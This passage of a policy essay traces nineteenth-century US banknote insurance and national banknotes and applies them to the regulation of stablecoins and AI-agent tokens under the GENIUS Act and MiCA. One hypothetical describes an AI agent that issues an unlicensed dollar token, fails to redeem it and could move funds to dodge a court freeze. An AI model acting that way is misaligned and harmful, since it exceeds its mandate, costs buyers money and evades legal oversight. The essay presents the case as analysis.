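In 1837 the state comptroller used the fund to redeem the notes of several troubled banks, which survived and paid the money back. But in 1841 four banks failed with claims of more than $1.7 million, and the fund had only $572,000. Three more failed the next year. New York had to sell nearly $1 million of its own bonds to cover the shortfall, and the surviving banks gradually repaid the state through their contributions to the fund.

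Everyone eventually got paid, though some had to wait until 1847. The fund paid out only after a failed bank's assets had been sold. Clement reports that people who needed money sooner commonly sold their notes at 30 to 50 percent below face value.

After 1842 the fund covered only notes, not deposits. The reasoning was that people could choose where to deposit their money but had much less choice about whose notes they received. The fund also struggled to attract new members, because New York's free banks backed their notes with bonds and stayed outside it.

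Vermont copied the fund, and its version never had more than 16 member banks. One failed in 1839, and its creditors waited 12 years for full payment. At 6 percent interest, a dollar paid that late was worth about 50 cents on the day the bank failed. Creditors of a second bank, which failed in 1857, got less than half of what they claimed.

Michigan's fund was almost useless. It covered the free banks of 1837 as well as chartered ones, but it collected only about $3,000 and spent all of it on administration. Banks began failing before the fund had built up any money, and it ended about $1.2 million short.

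### Indiana and Ohio

Indiana stayed closer to Forman's original idea. The State Bank of Indiana opened in 1834 with branches that were really separate banks, each with its own shareholders, notes and profits. The branches, which eventually numbered 13, had no insurance fund, but each was liable for all the debts of the others.

The branches also supervised each other. Each one chose a director for the State Bank's board, and the legislature chose the president and four more directors. The board examined every branch at least twice a year. It could limit a branch's lending and dividends, and it could close a branch for bad management, with no appeal to the courts. The bankers on the board had good reason to stop a reckless branch, since their own branches would have to pay if it failed.

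No branch failed in the roughly 30 years that Indiana's system and its successor lasted. During the 1850s they operated alongside Indiana's free banks, nearly a third of which paid their noteholders less than face value. This comparison makes the branches look somewhat better than it should, because they were established banks that didn't have to let newcomers join. The branches also stopped paying coin in May 1837, like almost every other bank in the country.

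Ohio set up a similar system in 1845, with about 33 branches and a guarantee that covered only notes. Each branch also put money equal to 10 percent of its notes into a fund. When a branch failed, the others paid its noteholders immediately and recovered what they could from the fund and the failed branch's assets. One branch failed in 1852 after an embezzlement and three more failed in 1854 because of bad assets, but their noteholders lost nothing.

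This protection was fairly expensive. By the FDIC's figures, Ohio's branches paid in an average of 0.8 percent of their notes and deposits a year, compared with 0.24 percent in New York. However, Ohio returned more than half of the money when the system closed.

### Did sharing the losses make banks safer?

Weber (2011), in *Bank Liability Insurance Schemes Before 1865*, argues that an insurance scheme controlled risk only to the extent that its member banks had both the power and the incentive to restrain each other. New York's banks had little of either, while Ohio's had the power but less incentive than Indiana's. Weber estimated that if one average branch failed, each of the others would lose about 20 percent of its capital in Indiana and about 5 percent in Ohio.

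Most of that gap comes from the number of branches. Twelve other branches would share a loss in Indiana, compared with about 32 in Ohio, so each Indiana branch's share would be about 2.7 times as large. The rest of the gap is probably due to Indiana's wider guarantee. In a larger group, each member bears less of any loss but also has less reason to watch the others.

Weber sees the same pattern in the Suffolk system, where one bank stood to lose if members failed and could demand repayment from them. Of the 354 member banks, 24 failed, compared with 47 of 325 banks in four other eastern states. However, the comparison of insurance schemes is based on only four states. Weber also found that insured banks as a whole failed somewhat more often than others and that neither type of scheme prevented panics.

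Goodspeed's county comparison seems to contradict Weber. Each extra year under mutual insurance of all debts was associated with a 1.2 percentage point higher chance of failure. Goodspeed thinks insurance gradually encourages banks to take more risk, even when other banks provide the insurance.

But Indiana had the only mutual scheme that covered all debts, and none of its branches failed. Goodspeed's summary figures put the failure rate under mutual insurance at 36.5 percent, even though only four member banks failed in Indiana, Ohio and Iowa combined. The rate is probably this high because Goodspeed counts a bank as failed when it stops lending. That would include banks that closed without losses, such as the original Indiana branches, which a new institution replaced in the 1850s. The figure may also include free banks that weren't in the scheme.

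The result is also fragile, because *Skin in the Game* (Goodspeed 2015), an earlier draft, found that longer mutual insurance was associated with fewer failures in ordinary years. Weber's explanation therefore fits the record better. The same way of counting also weakens Goodspeed's evidence for double liability, since a rule that reduced closures didn't necessarily reduce losses by as much.

### The national banknote

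Congress passed a law creating national banks in February 1863 and rewrote it in June 1864. As under free banking, anyone who raised enough capital could open one. Each bank deposited federal bonds with the Treasury and could then issue notes for up to 90 percent of the bonds' face value. The acts added several tools that states had already tried, including double liability and regular examinations. They also required banks to hold reserves, an idea that Representative Samuel Hooper took from Louisiana's law.

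The Comptroller of the Currency oversaw the national banks. The first Comptroller, Hugh McCulloch, had run one of Indiana's mutually liable branches. He told Congress in 1863 that if a national bank failed, the Treasury would redeem its notes in full even if the bonds behind them had lost value. Liberty Street Economics (2025), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports that more than 2,000 national banks failed between 1863 and 1935 and that their noteholders never lost anything.

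Some of the historians Carlson cites say the government didn't guarantee the notes itself and only made rules that ensured banks could redeem them. This is hard to reconcile with what McCulloch told Congress. The difference matters because, without a guarantee, $100 of bonds behind $90 of notes protects noteholders only until the bonds fall by 10 percent, and bonds in Illinois had fallen much further in 1861. The guarantee was never tested this way, since federal bonds held their value through the later panics.

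National banknotes were safe, but they didn't trade at par everywhere right away. At first, people could redeem them only at the issuing bank or its agent in a large city, so New York banks and brokers discounted notes from remote places, although the public generally didn't. In 1874 the Treasury began redeeming all national banknotes and required each bank to keep a deposit there equal to 5 percent of its circulation to fund redemptions. After that, the discounts disappeared.

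State banknotes still competed with national ones until Congress passed a 10 percent tax on state notes in 1865. Any bank that paid out state notes owed the tax. A bank that lent $100 in its own notes for a year at 6 percent would have earned $6 in interest and owed $10 in tax. State banks could stay open if they stopped issuing notes, but many became national banks instead, and the state insurance schemes closed as their members left.

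The tax applied equally to good and bad issuers. New England's notes, which people had accepted at par for decades, disappeared along with those of the remaining wildcat banks. Some private issue continued, because national banks were private companies. They issued notes until 1935, when the Treasury retired the last bonds that could back them.

### Sound money or war finance?

Congress wanted a safe, uniform currency and money for the Civil War, according to Bordo (2025) in *Stablecoins, the Genius Act*. The bond requirement served both aims, because banks had to buy $100 of government bonds for every $90 of notes they issued. The law initially capped national banknotes at $300 million, so issuing the full amount would have required about $333 million of bonds.

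Other parts of the law, such as redemption at par, examinations and double liability, did nothing to sell bonds and make sense without the war. The war's influence is clearest in the choice of government bonds to back the notes. In 1863 the government was fighting for its survival and had already stopped paying out gold, so it was not an obviously safe borrower. The notes could have been backed by coin and short loans, as Louisiana's rule required, but that would have raised no money for the army.

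The plan came rather late to help pay for the war, since most state banks converted only in 1865, when the fighting was almost over. The plan did far more for the currency, and Xu and Yang's work on small towns suggests that a uniform currency was worth having.

### Why the supply of notes responded slowly

A national bank had to buy bonds before it could issue more notes, and buying them wasn't always worthwhile. For example, a bank might pay $110 for a ten-year bond with a face value of $100 and yearly interest of $4. It would receive $90 in notes, leave $4.50 in the redemption fund and lend the other $85.50. It would pay 90 cents a year in tax on the notes and lose about $1 a year as the bond's value fell toward $100. Without the bond, it could have lent the whole $110.

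With *r* as the interest rate on loans, the bank's yearly gain from issuing the notes is:

*gain in dollars* = (4 − 0.90 − 1) − (110 − 85.50) × *r* = 2.10 − 24.5*r*

At a loan rate of 6 percent, the bank gains 63 cents a year. At 8 percent it gains 14 cents, and at 10 percent it loses 35 cents. Issuing notes was therefore least profitable when people were short of money, for example when farmers and merchants needed cash for the harvest, because loan rates rose at those times.

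Banks often issued fewer notes than the law allowed. Carlson reports that they issued more when the bonds backing the notes paid higher interest, and fewer when redeeming the notes was likely to be expensive. These reasons made sense for a bank but had little to do with how much currency the public wanted.

Safe notes also didn't make the banks safe. By 1870 deposits were about twice the note issue, and by the end of the century they were about seven times as large. Three nationwide panics disrupted the banking system between 1863 and 1913. People sold claims on frozen deposits at a discount, but they still treated notes as equal to coin. Congress created the Federal Reserve in 1913 partly so that the currency supply could grow when people needed it.

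### Britain and Canada kept private notes

Britain limited private notes instead of taxing them away. The Bank Charter Act of 1844 barred new note issuers in England and Wales and capped existing issuers at their recent average circulation. The Bank of England could issue £14 million against securities and had to back everything above that with gold or silver. Acts of 1845 barred new issuers in Scotland and Ireland too. Banks there could exceed their past average only if they held a pound in coin for each extra pound of notes.

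The supporters of these acts worried mostly that banks issued too many notes, so the acts limited the quantity of notes and provided no insurance. The acts had a similar weakness to the American system. In the crises of 1847, 1857 and 1866, the government had to let the Bank of England exceed its own limit so that it could keep lending. The caps also protected existing banks from new competitors. England's last private issuer stopped in 1921, but some banks in Scotland and Northern Ireland still issue notes.

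Canada let banks keep issuing their own notes and insured those notes. Under the Bank Act of 1890, each bank paid 5 percent of its average circulation into a redemption fund held by the government. When a bank suspended payment, its notes began to earn 6 percent interest. If its liquidators hadn't arranged to redeem the notes within two months, the fund redeemed them, and the other banks had to make up any shortfall over time.

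The interest gave people a reason to accept a failed bank's notes at par and, Carlson adds, encouraged liquidators to redeem them quickly. The fund was also large enough for ordinary failures. Canada had roughly 40 note-issuing banks, so if they had been the same size, each would have issued 2.5 percent of the notes. A fund equal to 5 percent of the notes could then have paid all the notes of two failed banks, even if neither had any assets.

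Canadian banks didn't have to deposit bonds. They could issue notes up to the amount of their paid-up capital, so a bank below that limit could issue more at harvest time and take them back afterward. Bordo notes that Canada had no banking panics and fewer bank failures than the United States, though he also credits nationwide branches and the larger banks' practice of taking over troubled ones. Noteholders had the first claim on a failed bank's assets, so some of the notes' safety came at depositors' expense.

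### Which rules depended on knowing the issuer?

| Tool | Before a failure | After a failure | Whom officials had to identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection and published accounts | Could expose a weak bank | No payment | The bank and its managers |
| Louisiana's 1842 rules | Kept coin and short loans on hand | Left assets that were easier to collect | The bank |
| Double liability | Made owners more careful | Raised money from owners | Every shareholder |
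| New York's Safety Fund | Did little to limit risk | Paid creditors, often years later | Member banks |
| Mutual guarantee | Let members restrain each other | Paid noteholders quickly in Ohio | Member banks |
| National banknotes | Tied notes to federal bonds | Treasury paid in full | The bank that deposited the bonds |
| Canada's redemption fund | Did little to limit risk | Paid noteholders with interest | Member banks |
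| 10% tax on state notes | Made issuing unprofitable | No payment | Any bank that paid out the notes |

Almost all of these tools worked only if officials could find the bank, which wasn't always easy in Michigan. Double liability was the hardest to enforce, because a receiver had to find individual shareholders who still had money. Bond deposits and insurance funds were easier to use, because officials had collected the money before a bank failed.

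The tools that paid after a failure also needed a debt to pay, and a standard Clanker token creates none.

The 10 percent tax fell on every bank that paid out state notes, including notes issued by other banks. It could therefore drive a note out of the banking system even if nobody owed a debt on it and nobody could find the people who had printed it.

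## Who oversees token issuers now, and does the law reach an AI agent?

Regulators in the United States and the European Union mainly oversee issuers that promise to redeem a token for money, and regulate tokens issued without such a promise much less. Neither jurisdiction lets an AI agent hold a license or owe a debt. When an agent's token fails, the authorities have to find a person or company behind it, or act through the businesses that handled the token.

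### The GENIUS Act

Congress passed the *Guiding and Establishing National Innovation for U.S. Stablecoins Act*, known as the GENIUS Act, in July 2025, but it takes effect on January 18, 2027. From then on, only three kinds of organization may issue a payment stablecoin in the United States: a subsidiary of an insured bank or credit union, an issuer approved by a state, and an issuer approved by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which also oversees national banks.

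Issuers must back every coin in full with reserves, which can include cash, bank deposits they can withdraw at any time, and Treasury debt with no more than 93 days to run. With a few narrow exceptions, they can't pledge or reuse those reserves. A free bank, by contrast, could lend out much of what it raised by issuing notes.

The issuer must publish its redemption policy and fees, and only a regulator may restrict redemptions. The act requires "timely" redemption but, contrary to Nic Carter's description, doesn't set a same-day deadline. An accounting firm must examine the issuer's monthly report on its reserves. The chief executive and chief financial officer must certify the figures, and knowingly certifying false ones is a crime.

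If an approved issuer fails, its coin holders share the reserves ahead of all other creditors. If the reserves fall short, the holders also have first claim on the issuer's other assets. Courts must try to order the first payments within 14 days of a hearing, whereas creditors of New York's Safety Fund banks sometimes waited years.

The government doesn't guarantee the coins, and it is illegal to tell buyers that it does. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent compared the act to the currency law of 1863, according to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026). The comparison holds for licensing and reserves, but the Treasury redeemed a failed national bank's notes in full and has made no such promise about stablecoins.

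Congress wanted the detailed rules by July 18, 2026, but the OCC did not issue its main rule until October 21. That rule leaves out money laundering and sanctions, which the OCC will cover separately with the Treasury. The OCC also had not yet said when it would start taking applications. Regulators may excuse applicants from the act's requirements for up to a year while their applications are pending, so some issuers could operate without full supervision until January 2028.

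### Will state supervision repeat free banking?

An issuer with no more than $10 billion of coins outstanding can choose state supervision. Bordo calls the free banking era a cautionary tale for these smaller issuers, because some states supervised their banks well and others badly.

The act partly addresses this problem by requiring a state's rules to be "substantially similar" to the federal ones and a committee of three federal officials to approve them unanimously. A state therefore shouldn't be able to accept the modern equivalent of Minnesota's railroad bonds as backing. In spring 2026, the lawyers Kalbaugh and Cohen doubted that state supervision would be much lighter than federal supervision, because the Treasury was measuring state rules against the OCC's detailed proposal.

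Similar rules don't guarantee equally good inspectors, though, and Michigan's law had also required coin in the vault. State-supervised issuers can also be large, since the $10 billion limit is about a quarter of USDC's reserves when Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023. In an emergency, the Federal Reserve and the OCC must give the state 48 hours' written notice before they act against one of its issuers. If AI agents can start a run within minutes, the run could be over before federal regulators can act, unless the state regulator limits redemptions.

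Bordo also thinks the act leaves too much unsettled about how different issuers' coins will trade at par and who will cover losses. The national banks needed years of additional Treasury measures to solve these problems. Since he spoke in October 2025, the OCC's rule has added standards for redemption. But the act still doesn't require issuers to accept each other's coins, and it provides no insurance for holders.

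### Tokens that promise nothing

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates a token sale if the sale involves an investment contract. In SEC v. W. J. Howey Co. (1946), the Supreme Court defined an investment contract as an arrangement in which people put money into a common enterprise and expect to profit from other people's work.

In February 2025, SEC staff took the view that typical meme coins, which people buy for fun or speculation, don't meet this test, because buyers hope that demand will rise, not that a manager will build a profitable business. The seller therefore doesn't have to register the sale, and buyers don't get the protection of securities law. The staff's view isn't binding, and other laws against fraud still apply.

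On this reasoning, a standard Clanker token is probably not a security. It could be one if its creator told buyers that an AI agent would invest the proceeds and raise the token's value, because buyers would then be relying on the work of the agent or the people running it. A creator can therefore avoid most of the rules by promising less, so the buyers with the weakest claims also have the least protection.

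The CLARITY Act, a bill on the structure of crypto markets, would have divided oversight of tokens between the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. It would also have required exchanges, brokers and dealers to register and to keep customers' assets separate from their own, according to the summary in Amendment's *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act of 2025* (2025). The bill exempted some decentralized finance, so it might have covered an exchange that listed an agent's token but not the pool where the token first traded.

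On September 15, 2026, the Senate failed to advance the CLARITY Act. The vote on whether to take up the bill was 49 to 50, short of the 60 needed, according to EconoTimes' *Lummis Frames CLARITY Act Dispute Around Crypto Contract Terms* (2026). CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026) reports that Democrats and a handful of Republicans opposed it. In mid-November, Daodu's *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over* (2026) still treated its passage as an open question. If the bill doesn't pass by early January, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

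### What Europe does differently

The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation, or MiCA, has applied in full since December 30, 2024. Under MiCA, an e-money token is any token that "purports" to hold a stable value by following one official currency. Only a licensed bank or electronic money institution may offer one to the public, and holders can redeem it at par at any time.

The American definition is narrower and covers only tokens that are meant for payments and that the issuer must redeem for money. A promise to redeem a token for another digital asset, even one worth a dollar, doesn't count. This matters for AI agents because an agent with a blockchain wallet but no bank account would most naturally pay holders in USDC.

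| What the issuer tells buyers | Payment stablecoin in the US? | E-money token in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| "Return a coin and we'll pay you $1 in the bank" | Yes, if meant for payments | Yes |
| "Return a coin and we'll send you 1 USDC" | Probably not | Probably |
| "The price should stay near $1" | No | Probably |
| Nothing about the coin's value | No | No |

An American issuer who used the second or third promise could still break the law by marketing the token as a payment stablecoin. Congress only asked the Treasury to study coins that, like TerraUSD, depend on another token from the same creator.

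MiCA also has rules for tokens that don't claim a stable value. The seller generally has to be a legal entity and publish a white paper describing the token, though small offers don't need one. A trading platform that lists a token on its own initiative has to provide the white paper itself. But MiCA's recitals exclude tokens with no identifiable issuer from the rules on issuers. The platforms and brokers that handle such tokens still need a license.

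### An agent launches a dollar

Suppose a man living in a country with no stablecoin law rents an AI agent, gives it a wallet and tells it to make money. In February 2027 the agent uses an American launchpad to create a token. On its website, the agent promises to pay one dollar from the man's bank account for each token anyone returns.

The agent sells 2 million tokens for $1 each in USDC, many of them to Americans. It redeems 600,000 and loses $1.05 million on trading and computing. When it stops paying, 1.4 million tokens are outstanding and the wallet holds $350,000, or 25 cents per token.

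The agent can't be the issuer under the GENIUS Act, because the act defines a person as an individual or some kind of organization. The man is the most likely issuer, because he gave the agent its goal and its money, and the promise was to pay from his account. American law generally treats a program as a tool of whoever uses it, and in most states software can make a binding contract even if nobody reviewed the terms.

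Even if he never told the agent to issue a currency, he could owe a civil penalty of up to $100,000 a day for issuing a dollar stablecoin without approval, because that penalty doesn't depend on what the issuer knew. If the agent issued tokens for 20 days, he could owe up to $2 million. His not having told the agent to do it could protect him from the criminal penalty of up to $1 million and five years in prison, which applies only to people who knowingly take part.

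The case against the AI model's developer is much weaker, unless the developer designed or sold the model for this purpose. It can also be hard to show that an AI caused a loss. Xia and colleagues describe how a misconfigured price feed caused a $1.78 million loss at Moonwell, a blockchain finance service. A label on a related code change indicated that someone had used an AI tool, but Moonwell's review didn't attribute the loss to AI-written code.

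The launchpad created the token and probably earned fees from it, but it didn't promise to redeem anything, so it is unlikely to be the issuer. It may be a digital asset service provider, which includes businesses that take part in "financial services relating to digital asset issuance" for profit. The act excludes software that simply runs on a blockchain and the people who build or operate it. A company that accepts requests and takes a cut therefore seems more likely to be covered than a contract like Clanker's factory, but nobody has tested this in court.

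If nobody can identify the man, the token still has an issuer in law, but holders have no one to sue. This is probably a bigger problem than the gap in the law.

### What could the holders and the authorities do?

The holders could sue the man for breaking his promise and perhaps for fraud. But they wouldn't get the GENIUS Act's special priority, which covers only approved issuers' coins. The act's fines go to the government. Someone holding $500 of the tokens also has little reason to hire a lawyer abroad, since the wallet could pay at most $125 on that holding.

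If the website had said only that the price should stay near a dollar, holders would have no contractual claim to a dollar and would have to show that the statement was misleading. If the issuer had promised nothing, they would need evidence of some other deception, such as false claims about who owned the supply.

Congress intended the ban on unapproved issuers to apply abroad when someone offers or sells a stablecoin to a person in the United States. American authorities could therefore pursue the man, but they would need his government's help to arrest him or seize his property.

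A court may be able to reach the money more easily than the man. The GENIUS Act requires approved issuers to be able to freeze their coins when they receive a valid legal order. If Circle, USDC's issuer, froze the wallet, a court could divide the $350,000 equally among the holders instead of letting the fastest take it. The agent could prevent this by exchanging the USDC for ether before the freeze, since no issuer can freeze ether.

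Authorities could also act against American exchanges. From July 18, 2028, exchanges generally may not offer Americans a payment stablecoin from an unapproved issuer. Foreign issuers' coins are restricted earlier. Once the act takes effect, exchanges can't offer them unless the issuer can freeze coins when ordered to. If the agent's token has no freeze function, an exchange would have to refuse it. But the act doesn't treat people who only supply a trading pool as service providers, so the pool could stay open.

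### Proposals for agents

The simplest proposal is to require every agent that issues a token to name a responsible person. Officials needed the same information to enforce double liability.

Today's technical standards mostly identify the agent rather than its owner. Xia and colleagues' formal model describes an agent by its blockchain identifier, keys, declared abilities, AI model and degree of autonomy, with no separate entry for the owner. They found that only 2 of 13 standards written specifically for AI agents were final. A register of owners' names would help only if somebody checked them, as the mostly empty entries in the existing agent registry show. Swindlers could also pay a poor person to be the named owner, so the responsible person would need some money at stake.

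That is the purpose of a bonded deposit, which the agent's operator would lose if the agent cheated. Blockchain systems already use a version called staking. A free bank's bonds did a similar job, although they existed to repay noteholders rather than to punish the owner. A deposit deters a seller who cares only about money if:

*chance of losing the deposit* × *deposit* ≥ *gain from cheating*

Suspected rug-pull groups made very roughly $100 per token. If cheats lost their deposits half the time, a $200 deposit would deter a typical rug pull, and at 6 percent interest it would cost an honest creator about $1 a month. But it would not deter the man in the example, whose agent lost over a million dollars of other people's money.

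The deposit should also be in dollars or something equally stable. If agents staked their own tokens, the deposit would lose its value just when holders needed it, as the southern bonds behind Illinois's notes did in 1861. Somebody would have to define cheating. For a stablecoin, the obvious test is a failure to redeem. For a token that promises nothing, a rule could bar creators from selling for a month, but selling on the 32nd day could hurt buyers just as much.

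Another option is to impose legal obligations on launchpads and exchanges. A launchpad could be required to check who requested a token, lock up the creator's share and show buyers how much insiders hold. The nearest precedent is the 10 percent tax on any bank that paid out notes issued by state banks.

Agents earned about $150 per token on Clawnch during the Moltbook boom, so Clawnch's 20 percent share came to roughly $38, enough to pay for a $2 automated identity check but not an hour of a lawyer's time. The duties would also not apply to people who have the technical skill to create a token without a launchpad.

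### A separate economy for agents

In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, use "sandbox economy" to mean a set of linked markets in which AI agents trade with one another. A sandbox can develop by accident or by design, and its boundary with the human economy can be more or less permeable. They think the world is drifting toward an accidental and very permeable sandbox.

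One way to strengthen the boundary is to give agents their own currency. Suppose two people's AI assistants both want the same holiday apartment. One assistant gives up the apartment, receives some of the agents' currency from the other, and later spends it on something its owner wants more. People would control where this currency could be exchanged for dollars.

Tomašev and colleagues hope this would keep a crash among fast-trading agents from spreading. They cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have made American share prices collapse within minutes. They don't propose complete separation, because a sealed economy would be useless to people outside it.

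A limit on exchange would slow a crash without removing the losses. If a company's agents hold $10 million of a currency and the currency's value halves, the company has lost $5 million whether it can sell today or next month. Agents might also trade the currency unofficially at a discount. Agents already pay mainly in USDC, so their economy is tied directly to the dollar.

The closest nineteenth-century parallel is Ohio's 1854 law against other states' small notes, which sent Indiana's notes back to that state and put heavy pressure on its banks. This suggests that it is safer to set a boundary before a currency spreads, because imposing one later could start the run it was meant to contain.

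Tomašev and colleagues also recognize that no single company or government can make the boundary. If one company kept its agents inside it and its rivals let theirs trade freely for dollars, customers would probably prefer the rivals.

### Would the rules protect incumbents or drive issuers abroad?

Fixed costs favor large issuers. If an issuer earns 4 percent on its reserves and spends $2 million a year on accountants, lawyers and compliance staff, it needs $50 million of coins outstanding to cover those costs. For an issuer with $10 billion outstanding, the same costs would take only 0.5 percent of its reserve income. Britain's acts of 1844 and 1845 protected existing banks more directly, by barring new note issuers.

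The GENIUS Act is more open than that, because regulators can reject a complete application only if they find the applicant's business unsafe, and the application counts as approved if they don't decide within 120 days. The act also makes entry harder for some very large companies. A listed company whose main business isn't finance, such as Google's parent Alphabet, needs unanimous approval from the same federal committee that reviews state rules. So the objection is right about very small issuers, but the act doesn't simply protect the biggest companies.

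Requiring a deposit and an identity check for every token would be harder on newcomers. A student whose agent launches a harmless token for a game would face the same $200 deposit as a serial swindler. Regulators could exempt small launches, as MiCA exempts small offers from its white paper requirement, but a swindler could then split a large scheme into many small ones.

The objection that issuers will move abroad is stronger, because software needs no office or vault. Wildcat bankers had to choose a remote town within reach of the people who used their notes, but an agent can run on a server in one country and sell tokens everywhere. Strict rules in a few countries could push the worst issuers elsewhere without protecting people who buy from them online.

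Stablecoin issuers have more reason to comply, because they need banks to hold their reserves and exchanges to sell their coins. Congress let foreign issuers serve Americans if their home country has comparable rules, they register with the OCC, and they keep enough reserves in the United States for their American customers. It also asked the Treasury to complete agreements with such countries by July 2027. Those agreements would cover stablecoins but not the tokens that come with no promise, whose creators can manage without a bank.
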